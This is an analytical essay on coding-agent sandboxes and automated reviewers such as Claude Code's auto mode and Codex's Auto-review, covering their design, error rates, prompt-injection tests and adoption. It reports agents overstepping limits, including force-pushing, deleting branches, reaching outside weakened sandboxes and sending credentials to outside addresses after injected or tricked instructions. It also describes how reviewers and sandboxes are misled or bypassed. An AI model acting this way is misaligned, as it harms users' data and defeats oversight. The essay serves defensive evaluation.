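| Flatpak | App packagers | Grant broad access | One package for many versions of Linux | Kept, often with wide file access |
| Deno's permissions | People running scripts | `-A` | None | Still the default |
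| Chrome's sandbox | Google's engineers | `--no-sandbox` | None | Kept, except in some automated tests |
| Containers | Developers | Extra privileges, or no container | The same environment everywhere | Very widely used |
| Workspace Trust | Editor users | One setting | None | On in Visual Studio Code, off in Cursor |
| Blocked install scripts | Developers | One option | None | Default in all the main JavaScript package managers |

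Chrome's sandbox is nearly invisible, the app store's is required for anyone who wants to sell there, and containers are useful in themselves. SELinux on servers had none of these advantages, and people turned it off. These cases fit the explanation that people accept a sandbox when it has at least one of the three. But that explanation is hard to test, because someone looking for one of these advantages can usually find it in any sandbox that succeeded.

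Blocked install scripts are an exception. Developers notice the block when a package fails to work, can turn it off with one option, and gain only security from it. The restriction still spread, and pnpm tightened it after more than a year of use. npm 12 is only five months old, so its default could still be loosened, but pnpm's default has lasted nearly two years.

Install scripts and SELinux seem to differ in how hard it is to make a narrow exception compared with removing the restriction. With npm, the developer needs only the name of the package to make an exception, and few packages need approval. With SELinux, the administrator had to understand labels to make one, but could run `setenforce 0` without understanding them. Deno's `-A`, Flatpak's access to the whole home folder and Chrome's `--no-sandbox` were also easier than making a narrow exception, and people used them. This difference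 in effort fits the cases better than invisibility or compulsion does, although it too comes from looking at the results afterwards.

By that standard, it is uncertain whether developers will accept agent sandboxes. Allowing one more web address in Claude Code is about as easy as approving an install script. For many other failures, though, running the command outside the sandbox is still the easier option. Developers will encounter those failures more often than packages that need an install script.

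Unlike SELinux, agent sandboxes are useful even to developers who don't care about security, because they reduce the number of approval prompts. But this is a weaker reason to adopt sandboxes than the one that made containers popular. Developers had to accept Docker's containers to get its reproducible environments, but they can get fewer prompts without a sandbox by using bypass mode, which removes more prompts than the sandbox does and breaks no commands.

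## Does automated review remove the need for a sandbox?

Automated review keeps most of the convenience of bypass mode and adds a second model that can block an action. Whether it can replace a sandbox depends first on its design. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026, reviews actions whether or not a sandbox is on, so a developer can use it instead of one. Codex's Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April, reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits, so it can't replace the sandbox.

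### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes a process with up to three checks:

1. Claude Code applies the user's rules and its own list of harmless actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no further review, because Git can usually undo a bad edit.
2. A fast filter judges everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
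3. If the filter blocks an action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning before it answers. The second verdict decides.

A broad allow-rule would let dangerous commands run without review. While auto mode is on, Claude Code therefore suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, and keeps narrow ones, such as one that allows `npm test`.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code hides the agent's explanations from it, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, and also hides the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. If the agent tries to follow a web page's instruction to post the project's passwords to an outside address, the reviewer sees only an attempt to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned. But the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent looked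 up a detail or invented it, such as the job number in a command to cancel "job abc123". A separate scan checks what the agent reads and warns the agent about text that looks like an injection.

When the automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, approval prompts return.

By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed more than 40 kinds of action that the reviewer blocks by default. They include deploying to production, overwriting a project's shared history and starting another agent with neither approval nor a sandbox. The reviewer also enforces restrictions from the conversation, such as "don't push". But a restriction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and removes the message that contained it. For restrictions that must hold, Anthropic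 recommends a fixed rule that denies the action.

### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent works in the same sandbox, but a second Codex agent, rather than the user, decides whether to approve its requests to act outside the sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. Under the `never` policy, the agent makes no requests, so the reviewer is not used.

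OpenAI gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic gives its own, including the agent's visible messages and tool output. The reviewer can also occasionally look things up. This access lets it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to hostile text.

When the reviewer denies an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result another way. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer judges the retry too and may deny it again.

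The bug fix from the beginning would go as follows:

| Step | Auto mode without a sandbox | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the faulty file | Runs | Runs in the sandbox |
| Install the package | Reviewer decides | Reviewer decides |
| Run the tests | Reviewer decides, unless a narrow rule allows it | Runs in the sandbox |
| Commit the change | Reviewer decides | Reviewer decides |
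| Push the branch | Reviewer decides | Reviewer decides |

Neither product would normally stop to ask the developer for approval. In auto mode without a sandbox, harmful code in the tests would run with the developer's full access to the machine if the reviewer missed it. Codex's reviewer never sees the tests, but the sandbox limits the damage they can do.

### What the reviewers get wrong

Both companies published error rates in the spring, measured on their own test sets.

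| Reviewer | Test set | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode, March | 52 real overreaching actions | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto-review, April | Real escalation requests that users at OpenAI had approved | Denied 0.9% |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic overreaching actions | Missed 9.7% |
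| Auto-review, April | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% figure matters most because those actions came from real work, but it is also the least precise. It represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from cases where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

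In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic has since made the standard stricter. According to its current documentation, even "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because the user has to name the branch.

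Some of the misses result from reducing interruptions. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower check cut false blocks to 0.4% but let more overreaching actions through. A company willing to tolerate more false blocks could use the fast filter alone.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions, against auto mode's 83%, but OpenAI wrote its cases for the test, while Anthropic used real ones. Auto mode did better on synthetic cases than on real ones. OpenAI's injection figure covers only attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. With destructive deletions and tampering included, auto-review caught 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. The 0.9% measures disagreement with users, who approve nearly everything, so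 it indicates friction rather than safety.

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 escalation requests and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, all 720 requests would have interrupted somebody, so stops fell 240-fold (OpenAI's general estimate is about 200-fold). One stop in about 3,300 actions is rare enough for an agent to work through the night. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

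At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False blocks could account for many of those sessions. They rarely disrupt the developer's work much, because the agent usually tries something else. But at this rate, false blocks alone would bring back approval prompts after about 5,000 harmless actions in one session.

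The spring figures describe older versions of both reviewers. Auto mode ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

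Auto mode stopped 89% of Anthropic's planted commands but few of those in *Shall We Approve?*, so no single error rate describes it. Developers can expect it to stop a blatant attempt to wipe a disk, but to be much less reliable when an action is harmful only because it conflicts with a preference the user didn't state.

### Does auto mode prevent damage in practice?

Automated review did better than manual approval in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

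But these are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each mode's sessions its safety systems flagged. If they flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, auto mode would have had more flagged harm per session overall. The comparison also doesn't separate sandboxed sessions from unsandboxed ones, which matters more for the choice between review and a sandbox. At best it shows that the reviewer does better than people answering prompts.

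Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each in July. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

| | With automated review | In bypass mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

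The bypass column explains most of the difference. The Claude models resisted almost every attack unaided, so auto mode had hardly anything to catch. Auto-review had far more attacks to catch, and attacks succeeded about 70% less often with it than in Full Access. Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole reduction. The attacks used browser tools rather than shell commands, so a sandbox around commands might not have stopped them in either product.

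Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, and an attacker can try attacks that the test didn't include. Convective's *Is Claude Code Auto Mode Safe?* reports that on 26 August the security blog Embrace The Red got past auto mode with a request to summarise a website, and an attacker's code ran on the user's machine.

### The dispute over replacing the sandbox

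Anthropic argues for auto mode mainly because a sandbox needs upkeep, whereas auto mode can judge an unfamiliar command without any preparation. Auto mode also needs some upkeep. By default it trusts only the current project and the servers the project already pushes to, so a company has to list its other repositories and storage, or the reviewer may block routine work. But Anthropic writes and extends most of the rules, so individual developers have less to do than with a sandbox.

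Zed's developers object that an agent can't reliably determine what its user would want, and that until somebody solves this problem, a sandbox is the best way to constrain the agent. In their example, a developer asks an agent to review a stranger's contribution to an open-source project. The contribution includes a changed instruction file that tells the agent to upload a secret key. A sandbox without network access stops the upload even if every model involved classifies the instruction as legitimate.

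Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) acknowledges that model-based protection will never be fully effective and "can't stand alone". It describes auto mode as intended for situations where no sandbox is available.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February, before auto mode existed, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine set-up work. One step was to read the employee's cloud login file and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a reviewer that checks whether the user wanted an action would have had no reason to block it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access work in this situation.

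Two things complicate that conclusion. By August, Anthropic had added a class of actions, including sending secrets to an outside address, that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request. Auto mode might therefore stop the same prompt today, although the August announcement doesn't mention a new attempt. Claude Code's own sandbox might have failed in February, because its default settings don't protect login files and an employee who already trusted the instructions could easily have approved the new address.

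A sandbox can also work as configured and still let data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that has to reach Anthropic's servers. Outside researchers showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make Claude upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on its list of approved destinations. Anthropic fixed this by restricting the proxy to the session's own key.

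Neither company presents review as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. When auto mode launched, Anthropic also continued to recommend running Claude Code in a sandboxed environment, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

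Zed is right about guarantees, but the value of a guarantee depends on what the agent can reach. If an agent attempts one seriously overreaching action a month, a reviewer that misses 17% of them lets through about two a year. That may be tolerable in a project with backups and no passwords, and Anthropic can fairly point out that many developers would otherwise run agents with no check at all. It isn't tolerable where one mistake can delete a company's production database, as at PocketOS.

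A sandbox can't block an unwanted action that falls within its limits. If the agent is allowed to access GitHub with the developer's login, the sandbox won't stop it from deleting the team's branches. A reviewer can at least check whether the instruction to "clean up old branches" covered deleting them. So even a developer with a good sandbox has some reason to want review.

### What independent researchers concluded

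Two academic surveys from 2026 cast doubt on whether a model's judgment is enough, though products have since changed. Wang, Li and Tian examined 59 papers and 21 agent products as of April for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. They reported that no product relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and took this as large-scale evidence that people are indispensable. Claude Code's auto mode was already available as a preview by then and has since become a default. The argument from industry practice is therefore much weaker, although Claude Code still applies the user's own rules and asks the user what to do after repeatedly blocking actions.

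Their other arguments have held up better. They point out that requests are often too vague to serve as a standard for judging actions, and that a more capable model can't supply information the user never gave. Auto mode's misses mostly came from misread consent, which fits this argument well. They also warn that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate its reviewer in the same way. Anthropic tries to reduce this danger by hiding web pages from auto mode's reviewer.

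Wang and colleagues also argue that people express their intentions more reliably than a model can infer them. A rule that allows reading only in the project folder needs no interpretation, so a computer can check it exactly. This argument supports sandboxes more than approval prompts, because a developer who sets a limit in advance has made a deliberate choice, whereas most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when it appeared in a prompt.

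In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that produces the same result every time. None fully achieved all three, but five combined little work with consistent enforcement, which suggests that developers needn't always choose between convenience and a dependable limit.

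The commercial agents mostly offered two extremes: frequent prompts, or an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. In Codex, Auto-review was off by default, and users could turn it on only for a whole session, not for particular tools. Claude's chatbot sometimes approved the creation of an email draft without asking, even with the permission set to "Needs approval". The researchers reproduced this at least three times.

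The criticism fits the chatbot better than it fits today's coding agents. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and lets users write their own. Claude Code can print its full list of rules and keeps a list of recently blocked actions that the user can approve. Users still can't see everything, because in most sessions they now see the name of a rule when an action is blocked, but no written explanation. Michael and Roesner also describe auto mode as a setting users can switch on, which understates its importance now that many sessions start in it.

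### Using both at once

Claude Code can combine auto mode with its sandbox, which removes some of the sandbox's friction. The agent lists the internet addresses a command needs, and the reviewer evaluates them together with the command. If the reviewer approves, the sandbox opens those addresses for that command only. The developer doesn't have to list addresses in advance or answer a prompt for each new one, and the sandbox still limits file access.

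This matters most when a command does more than its text shows. The text `npm install` doesn't show what a package's install script will do if the project allows it to run. Without a sandbox, an approved script can read the developer's login keys and send them anywhere. With both review and a sandbox, the script may still be able to read the keys, but it can connect only to the addresses the reviewer approved for the installation.

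In Codex, either the sandbox or the reviewer usually protects against a harmful action, but not both, because the reviewer doesn't see what happens inside the sandbox and a command it approves can run outside. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or write an innocent-looking escalation request.

Review can also help when a sandbox has a gap. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this by up to 96%, and Anthropic used the same tests to tune auto mode. The scenarios were meant to be tempting, so the rates don't apply to ordinary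 work, but they suggest that a capable agent may find a gap its user doesn't know about.

When Anthropic's server is reviewing Claude Code's actions and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. But when the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A developer who has turned on both protections and misses the warning may then be relying on the reviewer alone without knowing it.

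Developers who combine automated review with a sandbox still have to maintain the sandbox. When the reviewer handles too many routine requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding one scratch folder or allowing `cargo test`. Codex saves its review sessions, so the developer can ask the agent to go through them and suggest which exceptions to add.

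## What do developers choose now, and who makes the choice?

Company figures from 2026 show that most users of Claude Code have turned off at least some approval prompts. The figures are much weaker evidence of whether developers want a sandbox, partly because software makers and employers often decide whether to use one before a developer opens the product.

### How users get rid of prompts

Anthropic has published figures for June 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. About 62% of users had entered bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

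At least 62% of users had turned off some prompts. The share could be higher, because it is unknown how many of the people who wrote rules are also in that 62%.

The 62% combines very different behaviour. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" for `npm test` has removed one harmless prompt and still sees the rest, while someone in bypass mode sees almost none. A person who tried bypass mode once counts the same as one who uses it every day. The share of sessions better reflects what people do regularly, although heavy users contribute more sessions than occasional ones.

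Many of the handwritten rules were very broad. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python or Node. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; in the second, about 24% of all users did. Either way, many people who appeared to be using approval prompts had a rule that let the agent do almost anything without asking.

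According to Anthropic, the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some growth is likely even if nobody's attitude changes, because people usually keep the rules they write, so the total builds up the longer they use the product.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with `python`, but don't give a percentage. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which let the agent start a second Codex without approval prompts or a sandbox. These people worked for the company that makes the agent, so they probably understood the risk better than most users.

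A rule like this removes more protection in Codex than in Claude Code's Manual mode, because in Codex it lets the matching commands run outside the sandbox as well as without a prompt. An employee with such a rule would still count as a sandbox user, even if most of the agent's scripts ran with full access to the machine.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that users tend to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the top users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a time. As tasks became more complex, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

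Experience may not be the whole explanation. People who disliked handing over control may have stopped using Claude Code early, leaving users who were more comfortable giving up control from the start.

### How many agents run in a sandbox

The 25% of sessions in bypass mode could include some of the best-contained agents as well as the most exposed, because Anthropic's figure doesn't separate sessions by where the agent runs. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, so a developer who follows this advice has accepted a stricter sandbox than the one built into Claude Code. A developer who uses the mode directly on a laptop has rejected both approval prompts and a sandbox.

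The announcement with the June figures shows that many users wanted fewer prompts. It doesn't give the number of people who had turned on Claude Code's own sandbox, so it's unclear how many of those users tried a sandbox as the solution.

Cursor has published a more direct count. Haugland reported in February 2026 that a third of requests on supported platforms used the sandbox, but didn't say how many users had access to it by then. If the sandbox was available for only half of the requests, people used it for about two-thirds of those, but if it was available for all of them, people used it only a third of the time. The two rates would suggest opposite conclusions about how well developers liked it.

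Some of Cursor's sandboxed requests may also reflect an employer's decision. Cursor builds the sandbox's rules partly from administrators' settings, and Haugland mentions large customers such as Nvidia in the same sentence as the one-third figure.

At OpenAI, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens that staff used in Codex's desktop app in April. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) Auto-review keeps the sandbox on, so most of this work was sandboxed, except for actions that the reviewer or a saved rule allowed outside it. However, Auto-review is most useful in long sessions, which use far more tokens than short ones, so a minority of employees could account for most of the tokens.

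Most practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. This suggests there will be some demand for sandboxes, but it doesn't show how many people will set one up.

### What a new user gets

Codex, Claude Code and Zed each start a new user with a different arrangement. The table gives their defaults in late 2026.

| Product | Sandbox | Who decides when an action needs approval |
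|---|---|---|
| Codex | On, without network access | The user, unless they turn on Auto-review |
| Claude Code in a terminal or Visual Studio Code | Off | An automated reviewer |
| Claude Code in an organisation with its HIPAA configuration | Off | The user |
| Claude Code started by a script | Off | Nobody, so the action fails unless a rule or another program allows it |
| Zed's own agent | On for shell commands and fetching web pages, except in native Windows shells | The user |

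Anthropic keeps Manual mode as the default for organisations configured for HIPAA, the American law that protects medical information, but their developers can switch to auto mode.

On 14 August, auto mode became Claude Code's default on individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers, and people who use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, still started in Manual mode, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them to auto mode within about a month but took slightly longer. Its changelog for 28 September lists auto mode as the default "on every plan and provider".

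Auto mode is therefore now the default for enterprise customers too, if they have a recent version of Claude Code and their administrator hasn't chosen something else. In late October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week for individual and Team plans, and that it would email enterprise administrators before changing their organizations' default.

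With its current default settings, Claude Code neither asks for approval often nor runs in a sandbox. Anthropic says in its documentation that hands-off work in auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, though one adds protection. OpenAI and Zed chose to rely on a sandbox first and have the user handle exceptions.

### Why staying with a default is weak evidence

Jeroen Vonk, a developer who writes about AI tools, moved all of his work to auto mode in June, when he had to turn it on himself. After auto mode became the default in August, he pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) that a default also applies to everyone who has never thought about it. A count of auto mode users would not distinguish Vonk from somebody who never noticed the change.

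Suppose that, out of 100 developers, 10 insist on approval prompts, 10 insist on automated review and 80 keep the default. If the default is prompts, 90 use prompts. If the company then changes the default to automated review, 90 use automated review, although nobody's preferences have changed. Only the 20 who insist on one or the other provide any evidence of what developers want, and they are evenly split.

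Claude Code shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode by default. If a user had already chosen a different default, Claude Code keeps it and asks once whether to change it. The answers to that question would be better evidence of developers' preferences than the number of auto mode sessions, because those users had already chosen a default and would have to choose again.

Claude Code also makes it easy to move to auto mode. In Manual mode, the approval prompt for a shell command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode for the rest of the session. When Claude Code presents a plan, the first option usually approves the plan and starts work in auto mode. Since September, its `/insights` report has estimated how many of the user's recent prompts auto mode could have handled. Anthropic has stopped charging for the reviewer, which removes one reason to avoid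 auto mode.

The sandbox takes more effort to turn on than auto mode, because the user has to know about it and set it up. If far more people use auto mode, some of the difference will be due to these extra steps.

Anthropic has its own reasons to prefer auto mode. It believes the reviewer is safer than a typical person answering prompts, and has published evidence for this. But it also sells the use of its models, and an agent that can work for hours without stopping uses them more. Both reasons favor the same default, so the choice doesn't show which mattered more.

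The June figures are stronger evidence of what users want, because they record people moving away from the default. Claude Code has never started in bypass mode on its own, so someone had to turn it on, either for a single session or as a lasting setting. This shows that many people disliked the prompts enough to give up the protection, but they may have had no objection to sandboxes. Bypass mode was the quickest way to stop the prompts, and some of them may never have heard of `/sandbox`.

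Neither the user nor the employer has full control over the mode. Anthropic can temporarily turn off auto mode from its servers, and new sessions then start in Manual mode. A project's settings can also choose certain modes, such as one in which Claude Code plans before it edits anything. But they can't start a session in auto mode or bypass mode, presumably to prevent people from weakening other users' protection through the settings in a published project.

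### What employers decide

OpenAI doesn't let its own staff turn off Codex's sandbox. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a requirement that employees can't override, which permits the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes but not Full Access. Codex can connect to a list of expected sites without asking, can't reach blocked ones such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

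The company has also done a lot to reduce friction. Its sample settings let Codex write anywhere in an employee's development folder, so the agent doesn't need a new exception for each project. Common harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. Auto-review handles the remaining requests. Logs show how often the network limits block something or cause a prompt, so the company can see what still needs adjusting.

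OpenAI can fix these problems once for everybody, whereas a developer working alone would have to find and fix them one at a time. Google and the phone makers did much the same when they made SELinux compulsory on Android. But making the sandbox more convenient has reduced its protection. An agent that goes wrong in one project can damage every other project in the development folder, and a command that runs outside the sandbox has none of its limits.

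OpenAI's employees can't choose Full Access, so the company's internal usage doesn't show whether they would prefer it. The sample settings also turn on Auto-review. If staff already had those settings in April, Auto-review's large share of their tokens would partly reflect the company's choice too.

Companies that use Claude Code can also make the sandbox compulsory. According to Anthropic, an administrator needs three settings to do this properly:

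- `enabled` turns the sandbox on.
- `failIfUnavailable` keeps Claude Code from starting if the sandbox can't run.
- `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, set to false, stops the agent from retrying a failed command outside the sandbox.

If a company sets only `enabled`, Claude Code can still start without the sandbox, and developers can still approve commands to run outside it. The company may therefore think it has a firmer limit than it does.

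Strict settings can also lock people out. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so `failIfUnavailable` would stop Windows developers from using the product. Anthropic suggests applying these settings only to Mac and Linux machines, or having Windows users work in WSL2 or a container. A company with many Windows machines therefore has to either exempt a large group of staff or change how they work.

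Developers have been able to weaken even a compulsory sandbox. Claude Code combines some lists of exceptions from the employer's settings with those from the developer's, so a developer could add a troublesome tool to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. In late September, Anthropic stopped project settings from turning off or loosening a sandbox that an administrator requires. Claude Code now also ignores exceptions saved with a project if the employer has banned unsandboxed commands. These changes don't cover the developer's personal settings, so exceptions added there may still work.

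Even under the strictest setting, commands that a developer types into Claude Code's command prompt run outside the sandbox. This is sensible, because the developer could run the same commands in an ordinary terminal. But it also lets developers run blocked commands on the agent's behalf, which they probably will do when they get frustrated.

An employer has similar control over auto mode. It can choose the mode sessions start in, which developers can usually still change, or it can remove auto mode. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used these settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. The company had given Claude Code to staff in every department, so many of the 550 are presumably not developers. A count of auto mode users would include all 550, even though the company made one decision for everyone.

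Employers also influence developers' choices by ruling out alternatives. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated watching over approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. One engineer, Kai Zhou, started building a tool that sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack. He dropped it when Anthropic released auto mode.

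Zhou's project is better evidence of demand than people keeping a default setting, because building it took work. But it shows demand for fewer prompts at a company, Nuro, that didn't allow bypass mode. If Nuro had allowed it, Zhou might have had no reason to build the project.

### Developers who change mode with the task

Some developers use several modes, so asking which one a developer prefers can be misleading. Zhou now uses auto mode for all of his coding and often has three or four sessions open at once. But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he goes back to approving its work before anything is sent.

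Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, makes a similar exception for production systems. He usually works in auto mode, in sessions of about 20 minutes. When the agent changes live infrastructure, he switches to a mode that approves file edits automatically but lets him check other actions by hand. He told Vorwerck that the time saved has to be weighed against how catastrophic a mistake would be, which is close to Herley's argument about when a precaution is worth the effort.

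Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. He doesn't like the agent to communicate for him. A sandbox would be a poor way to enforce this preference, because the network connection that lets an agent read messages may also let it send them.

These engineers still want to approve a few kinds of actions themselves. They choose which ones based on who or what a mistake would affect, whereas a sandbox sends the user a request whenever an action crosses a technical limit. Both criteria can apply to the same action, such as an agent's attempt to reach a production server, but a sandbox can also block a harmless package download.

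The engineers aren't typical users. Anthropic chose them for an article promoting auto mode, which it published on the day it announced the new default. Unhappy customers wouldn't have appeared in it. Gusto also had other protections, including a controlled gateway between its agents and outside tools, so its engineers could use auto mode without relying on it alone.

### Do auto mode users get more done?

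Anthropic says that, among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused that increase, employers would have a strong reason to choose it. But Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whom it compared these users with, how long it measured them or whether it adjusted for differences between the groups.

The main problem is self-selection. When Anthropic published the figure, Enterprise users had to turn auto mode on or have an administrator do it, and Team users would not get it by default for another week. Early adopters are often the people who already use the agent most. If they were already shipping five pull requests per week and everyone else four, Anthropic would have found a 25% difference even if auto mode had no effect.

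Time saved on prompts could explain some of the increase. If a developer gets 100 prompts a day and loses 30 seconds on each, as assumed earlier, prompts take up 50 minutes. Removing all of them would give the developer about 12% more working time in an eight-hour day. To get 25% more, the developer must have been losing 96 minutes a day, or almost a minute per prompt. That is possible for someone who finds it hard to get back to work after an interruption, but too much for someone who was just watching the agent.

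Auto mode can also increase output while the developer does something else. Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. This makes a productivity gain plausible, although people may also give auto mode longer tasks, which would raise the figure even if the reviewer had no effect.

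The number of pull requests is an imperfect measure of useful work. A pull request can contain one corrected word or a month of programming, and an agent may split a job into more of them than a person would. Each one also needs review, and if developers approve an agent's code as quickly as many of them approve its commands, a higher count could mean more unreviewed code is reaching the product.

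Anthropic could test the claim much better with data from after 14 August. Many people started using auto mode on that date without choosing it, so the company could compare the change in their output with the change for Enterprise users, who kept the old default for another six weeks. New models and other changes would have affected both groups. Garner Health moved everyone at once, which also avoids self-selection within the company, but it introduced standard workflows at the same time as auto mode, so their effects are hard to separate.

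Even if the 25% figure were reliable, it would mostly reflect the benefit of fewer prompts, and a sandbox also removes prompts. To choose between the two, an employer would need to know how many pull requests developers ship with a well-maintained sandbox, after accounting for the time they lose when it breaks a command.
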